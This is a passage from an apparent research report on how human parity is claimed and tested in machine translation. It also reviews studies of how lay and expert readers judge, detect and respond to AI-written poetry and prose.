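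Translating from scratch and post-editing may produce different mistakes. Raters marked 1.22 errors per segment in translations from scratch and 0.81 in post-edited ones, but they marked slightly more major errors in the post-edited ones (0.36 against 0.30). Perhaps editors fix small slips in a machine draft but overlook some of its serious mistakes. To test this, raters would have to judge both kinds of translation on the same texts.

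### What changed between the rounds

The human translations did better in 2026 even though the machines had also improved, so the explanation must lie largely in the tests or the translators. The most obvious cause is the choice of languages, but results can move in either direction even for a single language pair. The human translation from Japanese to Chinese ranked second in 2024 and first in 2025, both times under MQM.

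WMT also switched to harder texts in 2025, which may have favoured human translators somewhat. But they won in fewer than half of the language pairs that year, so the harder texts alone can't explain the 2026 result.

Speech is a better candidate. It made up almost two thirds of the documents in the 16 language pairs in 2026, and translators had their clearest lead on speech. In the 2025 contest, speech was only one of four or five kinds of text of roughly equal length.

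The change of rating method probably helped the human translation a little. In 2026 raters saw several translations side by side, a method that had raised the human version from fifth place to third in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment. The machine still ranked higher there, so side-by-side rating alone is unlikely to explain a first place.

The remaining explanation is the translators, who may have done better work because of the new instructions or because sponsors hired better agencies. These ratings can't show how much this mattered, because no text was translated under both the old and the new instructions. Commissioning both translations for even a few hundred segments, and mixing them in the same evaluation, would show the difference.

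### What "human level" can mean

Suppose five professionals translate the same documents and score 76, 79, 82, 85 and 88, while a machine scores 84. The machine beats the average translator by two points but loses to two of the five. It would appear eight points better than a human if the test used only the weakest translator, and four points worse if the test used only the best.

The average of the five is the right standard for a client who would otherwise hire whichever freelancer is available. WMT doesn't measure that average, because it usually has one human translation for each language pair, from one agency. Even if raters score more segments, comparing a machine with one agency can't show how it ranks among translators.

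Other clients buy a translation that a second person has revised. This is a higher standard if the reviser checks the source, but revision can also make a translation less accurate, as it did in Läubli and colleagues' edited version. If the agency starts from machine output, the standard also depends on the machine. Matching a post-edited translation then means that the editor added nothing that raters could detect, which is a different finding from matching someone who translated the text alone.

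The highest standard is the best translation that skilled people could produce with enough time. In 2025, at least one competing version of most segments scored 90 or more, but even the top system in a language often scored lower. Picking the best version of each segment would therefore have beaten any single competitor, though by less than the difference in scores, because the highest of about 20 ratings is partly luck.

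Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's human translations don't necessarily get the revision that a sworn translation or a published book gets. A machine that matches those translations may therefore still fall short of a book that a translator and an editor worked on for months. Of the studies described so far, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest to testing machines against that standard. It used published literary translations, and professionals nearly always scored them above the output of the strongest systems of 2024.

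## How judgments become a score and a verdict of parity

In 2018 Microsoft's team counted it as parity if raters' scores for AI and human work showed no statistically significant difference. That rule makes a verdict of parity more likely in small tests, because a team that collects fewer ratings is less likely to find a difference.

### Testing for equality

An ordinary significance test assumes that two translations are equally good and checks whether the scores would be unlikely if that were true. If the test finds no significant difference, the translations may be equal, or the test may be too small to tell them apart. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on shrunken language models, the researchers committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

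An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two versions differ by at least some margin m, and the data have to rule this out. The usual procedure is a pair of one-sided tests, one to check that the machine isn't worse than the human by m or more and the other to check that it isn't better by m or more. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, the versions are equivalent within the margin. Both succeed exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

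*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares two AI systems for adjusting sound, using a five-point scale and an equivalence margin of 0.25. The interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems counted as equivalent, although one was probably slightly better.

The result depends heavily on the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on the 100-point ESA scale, which was about 0.2 standard deviations of its scores and less than raters typically disagree by. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) derives the margin from the variation between human annotators. This bases the margin on observed disagreement, but careless raters who disagree widely would widen it and make parity easier to reach.

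An equivalence margin of 0.2 standard deviations could reverse the verdict on Microsoft's system. When Graham and colleagues retested it on text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 0.107 standard deviations higher, a significant difference. By this report's calculation, which treats the roughly 900 segments per version as independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.19. The same ratings therefore show that the human translation was better and that the two were equivalent within 0.2 standard deviations. With a margin of 0.1, they would not count as equivalent. Testers should fix the margin before seeing any scores and base it on the smallest difference that would matter to the people who use the translations.

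An equivalence test also fails a machine that is clearly better than the human. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. In its simulations, a model better than the humans passed the equivalence test only 3.0 percent of the time. It passed a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the model not be worse than the humans by more than a margin, 98.4 percent of the time. A developer who means "at least as good as a human" needs only the non-inferiority test, which also requires fewer items.

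### How many judgments a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. If raters choose between a human and a machine translation, the number of judgments needed, leaving out ties, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²,

where d is the distance of the true preference from an even split. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two nearly equal options. For a 60:40 preference, d is 0.1 and n is 196.

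An equivalence test needs slightly more judgments. If raters truly have no preference, the sum in brackets becomes 1.645 + 1.28 and d becomes the equivalence margin.

| Split | Judgments to detect this preference | Judgments to show that any preference is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 196 | about 214 |
| 55:45 | 784 | about 856 |
| 52:48 | 4,900 | about 5,350 |

The last column is the best case. If the true split is 53:47, showing that it is closer than 55:45 takes about 3,900 judgments.

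Graham and colleagues made similar calculations for the rank-sum test that WMT uses. They considered two versions so close that a translation from one scores lower than a translation from the other 47 percent of the time. The test would detect this difference 81 percent of the time with 1,485 segments, but only 8 percent of the time with 55 documents, the number they give for Läubli and colleagues' experiment.

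They present the low power of Läubli and colleagues' experiment as a weakness, but low power is mainly a reason to distrust ties, and the experiment found a significant human lead on whole articles. The more relevant worry is that small studies that find a difference tend to overstate its size.

All these numbers assume independent judgments, which repeated judgments by the same rater are not. If each rater makes k judgments and any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then N judgments are worth only

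N / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose eight raters make 98 judgments each, for a total of 784. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces their value to about 398. To make up for this, the eight raters would have to make about 4,850 judgments each, while 16 raters would need to make only about 95 each. Hiring more raters is therefore much more effective than giving the same people more work.

Judgments of sentences from the same article are also correlated, because a translator who misunderstands the article's subject will probably make related mistakes throughout. With ten sentences per article and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of judgments needed rises from 784 to about 1,490.

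Repeated ratings of one sentence can also make a test look larger than it is. Graham and colleagues point out that Microsoft's main comparison had 1,629 usable judgments per version but only 181 different sentences, or nine judgments per sentence. They recommend reporting the number of different translations as the sample size, as WMT does. This is a little strict, since extra ratings cancel out some of the raters' quirks, but they can't show how the system handles other sentences.

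Common software makes it easier to test for differences than for equivalence. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents the annotation tool that WMT used in 2026. The tool's built-in analysis is a two-sided t-test at the 5 percent level, so a developer who wants to claim parity has to run an equivalence test separately.

### From marked errors to a score

MQM deducts five points for each major error, which significantly changes the meaning, and one point for each minor error, which is noticeable but does not significantly change the meaning. Some versions give critical errors a heavier weight. Kanojia and colleagues used a weight of 10 when they totalled the errors that an automatic metric had found.

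*Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020) reprints a German news sentence about an athlete who throws away his paddle for joy at the finish, knowing that he has done enough for at least a medal. The human translation begins "He threw his paddle with joy at the finishing line" and later leaves out "at least". An annotator who considers both faults minor would give a penalty of 2. Another might think that readers will picture the athlete hurling his paddle at the line and mark that fault as major, which would make the penalty 5 + 1 = 6.

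That single decision changes the score by four points, while in Freitag and colleagues' German data the best human translation led the best machine translation by an average of only 1.3 points per segment. Such decisions partly cancel out over many segments, but not if one annotator is consistently stricter and sees more of one system's output.

Popov and colleagues tried to reduce the jump in penalty between minor and major errors. In their RATE method, professional translators rate each error's severity from 1 to 5, and the total is the sum of these ratings. To compare RATE with MQM, the researchers count levels 2 and 3 as minor and levels 4 and 5 as major. Raising an error from level 3 to level 4 adds one point to the RATE total but four to the MQM penalty.

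ESA avoids the weights by having annotators give an overall score after they mark the errors. WMT ranks systems by this score, and the marked errors can give a different ranking. Popov and colleagues' data on English-to-Russian translations show this for three groups of raters who judged the same eight versions.

| Raters | Human's rank by overall score | Human's rank by MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|
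| WMT's raters | 3 | 1 |
| In-house assessors | 3 | 4 |
| Professional translators | 1 | 3 |

The human translation did better by penalty with WMT's raters and by overall score with the professional translators. Some of these gaps are tiny, and the professionals gave the human translation and Dubformer nearly the same overall score. But a developer who chooses between the two scoring rules after seeing the results has two chances to get a favourable rank.

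### Several translations on one screen

In 2026, WMT collected its human scores with contrastive ESA, which puts several translations of a document on the screen together. The method still shows how good each translation is, which a ranking does not. In an English-to-Japanese experiment, Zouhar and colleagues had two sets of professional translators rate all 97 segments, so they could also measure how the method affected speed and agreement.

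| Versions on screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters' scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| Two | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| Three | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Four | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Showing raters three versions at once cut the time per translation by 31 percent, mostly because they read the source once instead of three times. It also gave the closest agreement between raters, and Zouhar and colleagues recommend it. Raters' agreement with their own earlier scores did not clearly improve, and was slightly worse with three versions than with one.

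Raters marked fewer errors when they saw more than one translation of the same text, although the researchers had expected that finding a mistake in one would help raters find it in another. Raters may have stopped marking harmless departures from the source once they saw that other translators had made similar choices, or they may have read less carefully. The results are consistent with both explanations.

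Clearer instructions also helped. The new method uses steps of five points and describes what they mean, so a score of 65 to 80, for example, means the text needs light proofreading. In a smaller trial with one version on screen, these changes alone reduced the gap between raters from 15.9 points under ordinary ESA to 13.4, and the number of marked errors rose from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment.

Even with three versions on screen, two professionals scoring the same translation differed by an average of 17 points. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the human by 1.9 points. With only 97 segments, a lead that small is probably noise, and the test is also too small to show that the two are equal within a narrow margin.

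There is better evidence that seeing translations together makes error marking fairer. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators used MQM on single translations and on pairs. When two Chinese to English translations shared an error, annotators marked it consistently in both 27 percent of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 67.5 percent of the time if they saw them together. For English to German, the rate rose from 45 to 79 percent.

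If a rater marks an error in one translation but misses the same error in the other, the translations appear to differ where they don't. Agreement between raters on which translation was better also rose but remained low, with alpha increasing from 0.23 to 0.36 for German and only from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese.

### Accuracy and fluency can point in opposite directions

The professional translators in Popov and colleagues' study gave each version one score for accuracy, which corresponds to adequacy, and another for fluency.

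| Version | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |

Two machines were ahead of the human on accuracy, but the human was ahead of every machine on fluency. The average makes the human and Dubformer look almost identical, although their strengths were different. In the Czech experiment by Popel and colleagues six years earlier, professionals similarly preferred the machine for adequacy and the human for fluency.

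The ranking therefore depends on how much each quality counts. Dubformer leads the human by 1.1 points if accuracy makes up 70 percent of the score, but trails by 1.2 points if accuracy makes up 30 percent. The two are level at about 51 percent. Claude 3.5 overtakes the human only when accuracy makes up more than 84 percent.

MQM also weights the two qualities, though implicitly. The translators found about twice as many errors of form, such as grammar and style, as errors of meaning (3.00 against 1.56 per segment). But errors of meaning were more severe on average (3.89 against 2.74), so more of them count as major and carry a five-point penalty. When Popov and colleagues added up the severities instead, the human, Dubformer and Claude 3.5 were statistically tied.

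The right weights depend on the text. Accuracy matters most in a dosage leaflet, but a reader of a novel may accept a small shift in meaning for a better sentence. The study shows that a tie in the overall score can hide a clear loss on the quality a reader cares about. It covers only one language pair and one human translation, so it can't show that machines are generally more accurate than translators.

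### Averaging by segment or by document

In the WMT ratings of 2026, the human post-edited translation ranked eighth when Kanojia and colleagues counted every segment equally, but second when they first averaged the scores within each document. Translation from scratch ranked first under both methods.

In the sample that covers Kanojia and colleagues' own entry, averaging by document instead of by segment more than triples the weight of speech. Raters scored each spoken document as a single segment, but a software document could have up to 37. Speech therefore supplied 1,516 of the sample's 7,666 segments (19.8 percent) but 1,516 of its 2,292 documents (66.1 percent).

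The table compares the post-edited translation with their machine entry on the texts that both covered.

| Average score | Human, post-edited | Machine entry |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Everything else, by segment | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Everything else, by document | 79.1 | 78.1 |
| All texts, by segment | 80.5 | 74.7 |
| All texts, by document | 81.8 | 69.1 |

On these texts, speech made up 21 percent of segments and 63 percent of documents. The human averages are therefore

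by segment: 0.21 × 83.4 + 0.79 × 79.7 ≈ 80.5

by document: 0.63 × 83.4 + 0.37 × 79.1 ≈ 81.8.

The human score rises because post-editors did better on speech than on other material, and the machine score falls because speech was the machine's weakest area. Without speech, the human lead is at most 2.2 points, and averaging by document reduces it to 1.0, which is not significant.

Both averages are valid. Averaging by segment estimates the quality of a random passage from the test, while averaging by document estimates that of a random document. A company that translates short videos may prefer to average by document. A third method would give each of the six kinds of text equal weight. By the author's calculation, the machine entry would then score 78.0 over its full sample, compared with 75.8 by segment and 67.4 by document.

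The organisers do not say in their data release which method the official score uses. Because the result depends heavily on the method, a tester should state both the method and the margin before the ratings come in.

### Looking for failures in single segments

An average can also hide a few very bad translations among many good ones. This matters most to users whom one serious mistake would harm badly. In their segment-level study, Graham and colleagues looked for such translations in the strongest results of WMT 2019. Facebook's system had tied with the human translator from English to Russian and beaten the human in both directions between English and German.

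One person's score for one segment is too noisy for this purpose, so the researchers picked 540 segments at random for each language pair and had at least 15 bilingual crowd workers rate the adequacy of each translation. The workers saw the source but did not know whether a person or a machine had produced the translation. After quality checks, 87,211 ratings remained. The researchers then counted the segments where one translation averaged below 50 out of 100 and the other averaged above 50.

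| Languages | Only the machine failed | Only the human failed |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 12 | 0 |
| English to German | 2 | 3 |
| German to English | 7 | 6 |

For Russian, the average scores were tied, but the machine was less reliable. It had all 12 failures, and a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests if both sides were equally likely to fail. One sentence mentioned an unknown person "on Capitol Hill", meaning someone who worked in Congress. The machine's Russian had the person standing on a hill, and it scored 3.3, compared with 78.9 for the human version. In another sentence, the machine translated "detained" migrant children as "delayed".

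Parity is better supported in the German results. Both sides failed rarely and about equally often, and Graham and colleagues found only a few seemingly random errors on each side. But again, not finding a difference doesn't prove there is none. Thirteen failures in German to English are too few to rule out that one side fails twice as often as the other.

The counts also depend on the cut-off. In English to German, the three human failures scored 46.5, 48.3 and 49.5, while the two machine failures scored 40.7 and 40.9. With a cut-off of 45, the machine would have had two failures and the human none.

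Some of the human failures look harmless. One translator converted the width of a "two-foot wide" hat brim to 60 centimetres, which most German readers would find more useful. Another wrote that Elon Musk planned to take Tesla off the "stock exchange" and scored 7.3, while the machine wrote "stock market" and scored 96.0. Graham and colleagues suggest that the choice of term caused the low score, but a professional translator would hardly consider it a severe error.

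These raters were crowd workers who judged adequacy one segment at a time, much as in 2018. The study therefore supports the German parity results under those conditions and weakens the Russian one, even though the conditions tend to favour machines. It doesn't show what professionals reading whole documents would have found.

### What a parity claim must state

A claim that others can check might look like this invented one:

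"We compared our system with one agency's revised translation, made without machine help, on German news articles and product videos translated into English. Twenty professional translators saw the full article or video and scored 1,500 segments from 500 documents. We averaged the scores by document. Before collecting the scores, we set a margin of 2 points out of 100. The 90 percent interval for the difference, which accounts for repeated raters and documents, was −1.4 to 1.1 for accuracy and −1.8 to 0.6 for fluency. The machine translation scored below 50 on 14 segments and the human translation on 12."

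A critic could dispute nearly every part of this claim. Two points may be too generous for contracts, or the agency may be weak. The claim is also explicitly limited to German to English translation of two kinds of text, so it has no bearing on novels or Japanese. The failure counts are informative, but the test doesn't establish that they are equal.

The developer should also publish the source texts, both translations and every individual score, labelled with its rater and document. Microsoft and WMT released their ratings, so Graham and colleagues could split the 2018 results by original language, and Kanojia and colleagues could average the 2026 results in two ways.

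## Lay and expert readers of AI prose and poetry

Professional translators can check a translation against its source, and many of the faults they catch are omissions and wrong words. A poem or short story has no source to check against, so if trained readers still judge AI writing differently than lay readers do, they must be responding to something other than accuracy.

Researchers have asked readers of AI prose and poetry who wrote a text and how good it is. Readers who prefer one text can't always tell who wrote it. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, readers who compared passages closely preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgments, but they struggled to say which version was the machine's.

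### Untrained readers and GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 crowd workers to guess whether a person or a machine had written short stories, local news articles and recipes. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words, some written by people and the rest by either OpenAI's GPT-2 or its newer GPT-3. Workers guessed right 57.9 percent of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9 percent of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than chance.

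With GPT-3, about two thirds of the guesses were "human". Many workers expected a machine to make grammar mistakes or be unable to write about feelings. One GPT-3 story described a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and a worker took that wish as proof of a human author.

Clark and colleagues then gave new workers some brief training. Accuracy rose to 52 percent with written advice, 55 percent with three practice texts and explained answers, and 53 percent with three pairs of human and machine texts. Only the practice texts made a significant difference, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. After the practice, the share of workers' comments about content, which is more useful to examine, rose from 25 to 50 percent, but they still didn't know what to look for in it.

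### ChatGPT's poems and famous poets

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five poems it wrote for each. Then 1,634 people each read five poems by one of the poets and five imitations of that poet, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they took the imitations for human work more often than they did the real poems.

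In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by AI and five by humans, from 1 to 7 on overall quality and 13 other qualities. The AI poems averaged 1.05 points higher for overall quality, and each scored higher than every human poem. Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems had no significant lead.

Porter and Machery think that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When people in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense and only 29 times that an AI poem didn't. Readers apparently mistook difficult poems for incoherent machine writing, and wrongly took their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a human wrote it.

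Nine in ten participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. Those with more experience of poetry did no better at guessing, but a sample with so few regular readers can't show much about experts.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, replied that AI and human poems are easy to tell apart. ChatGPT nearly always wrote in a regular metre, in four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. Davis proposed a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88 percent of both the AI poems and the human ones. Davis devised the rule after seeing these poems, but it also correctly classified 85 percent of the 702 poems in an anthology as human. The differences were visible in the text, and readers missed them because they didn't know what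 ChatGPT's verse looked like.

Some of the "AI" poems contained human writing. One of the Chaucer imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of the Dickinson imitations began with a whole stanza by Dickinson.

The choice of human poems mattered too. Porter and Machery avoided each poet's ten most popular poems, and Davis suspects that more accessible poets, such as Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker, would have done better with these readers. The experiment therefore shows that people who seldom read poetry prefer simple verse to difficult verse, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer AI verse to human verse of the same difficulty.

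In later tests, better-read participants were still unable to spot AI poems. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports a blind test with 50 humanities students and graduates, who judged 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the AI poems to be human. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry identified about 45 percent of the AI poems and wrongly called 57.5 percent of the human poems AI. The paper also gives a conflicting error rate for the human poems, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

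### Readers who recognise AI writing

Experience with AI seems to help far more than experience with literature. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines, and had a language model write another article with the same title and subtitle for each one. Nine freelancers judged the first 60 of these 300 articles. Four rarely or never used language models for writing, and five used them often, for example to edit text.

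The four inexperienced readers caught 56.7 percent of the AI articles but also flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, so they did little better than chance. Their confidence still averaged 4.03 on a scale of 1 to 5. The five frequent users caught 92.7 percent and wrongly flagged about 4 percent, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

The five frequent users then judged the other 240 articles, including AI articles that were paraphrased or generated with instructions to avoid detection. The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Individually they were less reliable, identifying between 59 and 97 percent of the AI articles. One reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author and identified none of the 30 articles written to avoid detection.

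Voting helped because the readers relied on different clues. On average each caught 87 percent of the AI articles. If five such readers made their mistakes independently, a majority would catch

0.87⁵ + 5 × 0.87⁴ × 0.13 + 10 × 0.87³ × 0.13² ≈ 98 percent,

which is close to the 99.3 percent that Russell and colleagues observed.

The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations, citing words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36 percent, including the habit of listing exactly three things. Other clues were flawless grammar, a lack of originality, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. One reader noticed the names, and 63 percent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 percent of Claude's included someone called Emily or Sarah.

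Many of these clues have little to do with quality. Quoting someone called Emily doesn't make an article worse, and only a reader who has seen many AI-written articles would find the name suspicious. The study tested only five skilled readers, on text from 2024 models, so it shows that some people can learn to recognise AI text but not how well they would recognise text from newer models.

### Trained writers before and after fine-tuning

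In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested judgments of quality. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, nearly all of them from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain.

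The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, leaving out the original passages the writers had worked from. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. Nobody judged their own work. For some pairs they chose the better-written passage, and for others the one closer to the author's style.

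Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make the preferences look more extreme than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds for the AI passage are p / (1 − p) and the odds for the human one are (1 − p) / p. The ratio between them is

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as a roughly eight-fold preference for human writing. But this means they chose the AI passage 27 percent of the time and the human one a little under three times as often. The table gives all the results as percentages. The figures before fine-tuning are this report's conversions, and those after it are the paper's estimates.

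| Readers and question | AI chosen before fine-tuning | AI chosen after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Before the AI was fine-tuned, readers' training made a large difference to which prose they preferred, even with no source text to check. General readers slightly preferred the AI's prose, while trained writers clearly preferred the human prose. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin.

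This result shows that experts don't always favour human work. The trained writers had rejected the kind of prose that the three models produced from a prompt, but when one model stopped writing that way, they mostly chose its passages.

Their agreement with each other supports this reading. After fine-tuning, their kappa for quality was 0.67, which by the author's calculation means that two of them chose the same passage about 84 percent of the time. Simple loyalty to human authors wouldn't explain this, because the passage they agreed on was sometimes the human one and sometimes the AI one.

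The human writers were at a disadvantage, however, because they imitated each author from 20 samples, while the fine-tuned model had trained on nearly everything the author had published. That should help the model most on style, where its lead was indeed larger. On quality, the confidence interval for the trained writers' preference runs from about 52 to 63 percent, so they may have preferred the model only slightly. The comparison also used only one fine-tuned passage per author, 30 in all, and none was long enough to test a plot.

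A harder test would compare AI imitations with the original authors' own writing. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* describes an essay in which Vauhini Vara reports that some creative writing students preferred AI imitations of authors such as Junot Díaz and Sigrid Nunez to the originals, or couldn't tell them apart. The trial was informal, but it suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on weak human imitations.

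### Did the writers dislike the prose or the author?

The trained writers may have recognised the passages that AI models produced before fine-tuning and marked them down for that reason. Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of these passages but only 3 percent of those produced after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the more likely Pangram rated a passage to be AI, the less often trained writers chose it. General readers' choices were much less closely tied to Pangram's ratings.

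The same pattern would appear if the writers disliked the features that mark text as AI-written. Clichés are one such feature, but their density explained only 16 percent of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' preferences. The rest could reflect subtler faults in the writing or a prejudice against AI.

The reasons judges gave suggest that they were responding to the writing itself. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the explanations of the same 28 writers and 131 general readers. The general readers mostly praised passages for flowing well, being clear or having an emotional impact, while the writers discussed narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and syntax. This evidence isn't decisive, because people can give respectable reasons for a prejudice, but the writers plainly didn't recognise every AI passage. In interviews,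 many who learned that they had preferred an AI passage said they had lost confidence in their own judgment.

Experts outside literature have also rated AI prose highly. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated answers that experts had written for a newspaper advice column and AI answers to the same questions. Without knowing which were which, they gave the AI answers 3.45 out of 5 for emotional empathy and the experts' answers 3.05. The AI's lead on scientific quality, 3.46 to 3.21, was not statistically significant.

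A much larger test of the general public came in March 2026, when *The New York Times* published a quiz that paired human passages with AI ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and that 54 percent preferred the AI writing. They treat this as independent support for their findings. But according to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the quiz had only five pairs, and the AI chose the human passages before writing its own versions. The 54 percent therefore describes preferences on very little writing, despite the number of readers. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, added that short passages don't require a writer to stay coherent for long.

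### What a label changes

Telling readers who wrote a text can change their opinion of it. Porter and Machery told some participants that a person had written all ten poems and told others that an AI had. The second group rated the poems 0.81 points lower for overall quality. The AI poems had a 1.05-point lead over the human ones, so a label could hide most of that lead.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a similar test with passages by the French novelist Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. The 556 participants saw them with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Labelling a passage as human raised participants' preference for it by 13.7 percentage points. The effect was 34.3 points when the researchers gave the same task to 13 AI models, so an automatic judge can evidently be more biased against AI than people are.

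Other researchers have found that author labels have little or no effect. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. Each of 254 people read one story with a label crediting a human writer, a label crediting Claude, or no label. On a 7-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was significant.

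The author calculates a 95 percent interval of −0.24 to 0.64 points for the difference between the human and AI labels, so a moderate penalty for the AI label remains possible. An average can also hide opposite reactions. Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, but those with a high opinion were not.

The label had a much clearer effect on how much work people thought had gone into the story. They estimated about 148 minutes for the human writer and 6 minutes for Claude. People who gave higher estimates also enjoyed the story more, although enjoying it may have raised their estimates.

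Readers form beliefs about the author even when a text has no label. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, studied an online test in which 11,123 participants guessed whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI, and then named a favourite. Participants judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent when others judged the same pictures. This happened with both AI and human pictures. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed Porter and Machery's ratings and found that readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human" for each extra point they gave a poem.

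Readers may take their enjoyment as evidence of a human author, or they may enjoy a work more because they already believe a person made it. In the poetry experiment, people rated each poem before guessing whether a person wrote it, but they could have formed a suspicion while reading. Guesses about authorship are therefore a poor test of whether prejudice affected ratings, because the ratings may have affected the guesses. Assigning labels at random avoids this problem. If an AI label lowered trained writers' ratings more than general readers', that would be direct evidence that trained writers are more prejudiced against AI work.

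Readers who judge a text differently when told whether a person or an AI wrote it aren't always making a mistake. Someone who values a poem as a message from another person has a reason to care who wrote it. A blind test measures how readers judge the text alone, so a labelled test is a better guide to what informed buyers would choose. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether readers would still prefer the passages from fine-tuned models if they knew AI had written them.

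### Better perception or a different taste

Trained writers might prefer different prose than lay readers do because they notice more in it, or because their education has taught them to like different things. Davis thinks both are possible in poetry. Davis considers it "close to being an objective truth" that a real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, because the real poem is richer and more thought-provoking. But Davis also says it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful, shallow imitation. A reader could notice everything an expert does and still want something easier.

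In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards asked students to comment on 13 poems without the poets' names. In George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne and gave a good deal of praise to some bombast by Alfred Noyes. Orwell concluded that many lovers of poetry can't tell a good poem from a bad one, but this assumes the critics were right about Donne. The students would probably have admired the sonnet if they had seen his name, which suggests that reputation shapes taste, and there is no reason to think critics are exempt.

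The trained writers may have agreed because they perceived the same faults or because they had learned the same preferences. All 28 came from the American programme system, so experts from other countries and literary traditions would provide a better test. If those experts picked the same passages, learned preferences would be a less likely explanation.

General readers barely agreed with each other about quality (kappa of about 0.1). Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes, but careless reading could produce the same low agreement. Asking each person to judge the same pair again a few weeks later would help distinguish the two explanations, because readers with firm but different tastes would repeat their choices more often than careless readers.

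Teaching could test perception more directly. Researchers could show general readers how to spot clichés or a shift in narrative voice, then have them judge new passages without hints. If their choices moved towards the experts', they had probably been missing something. If they could point out the clichés in a passage and still preferred it, the difference would be a matter of taste. The lessons could not tell readers which features are bad, since they might then just repeat what they had been taught. Time could be another test. Porter and Machery suggest that the human poems reward closer study, so readers who kept a human poem and an AI poem for a week might come to prefer the more difficult human one without any teaching.

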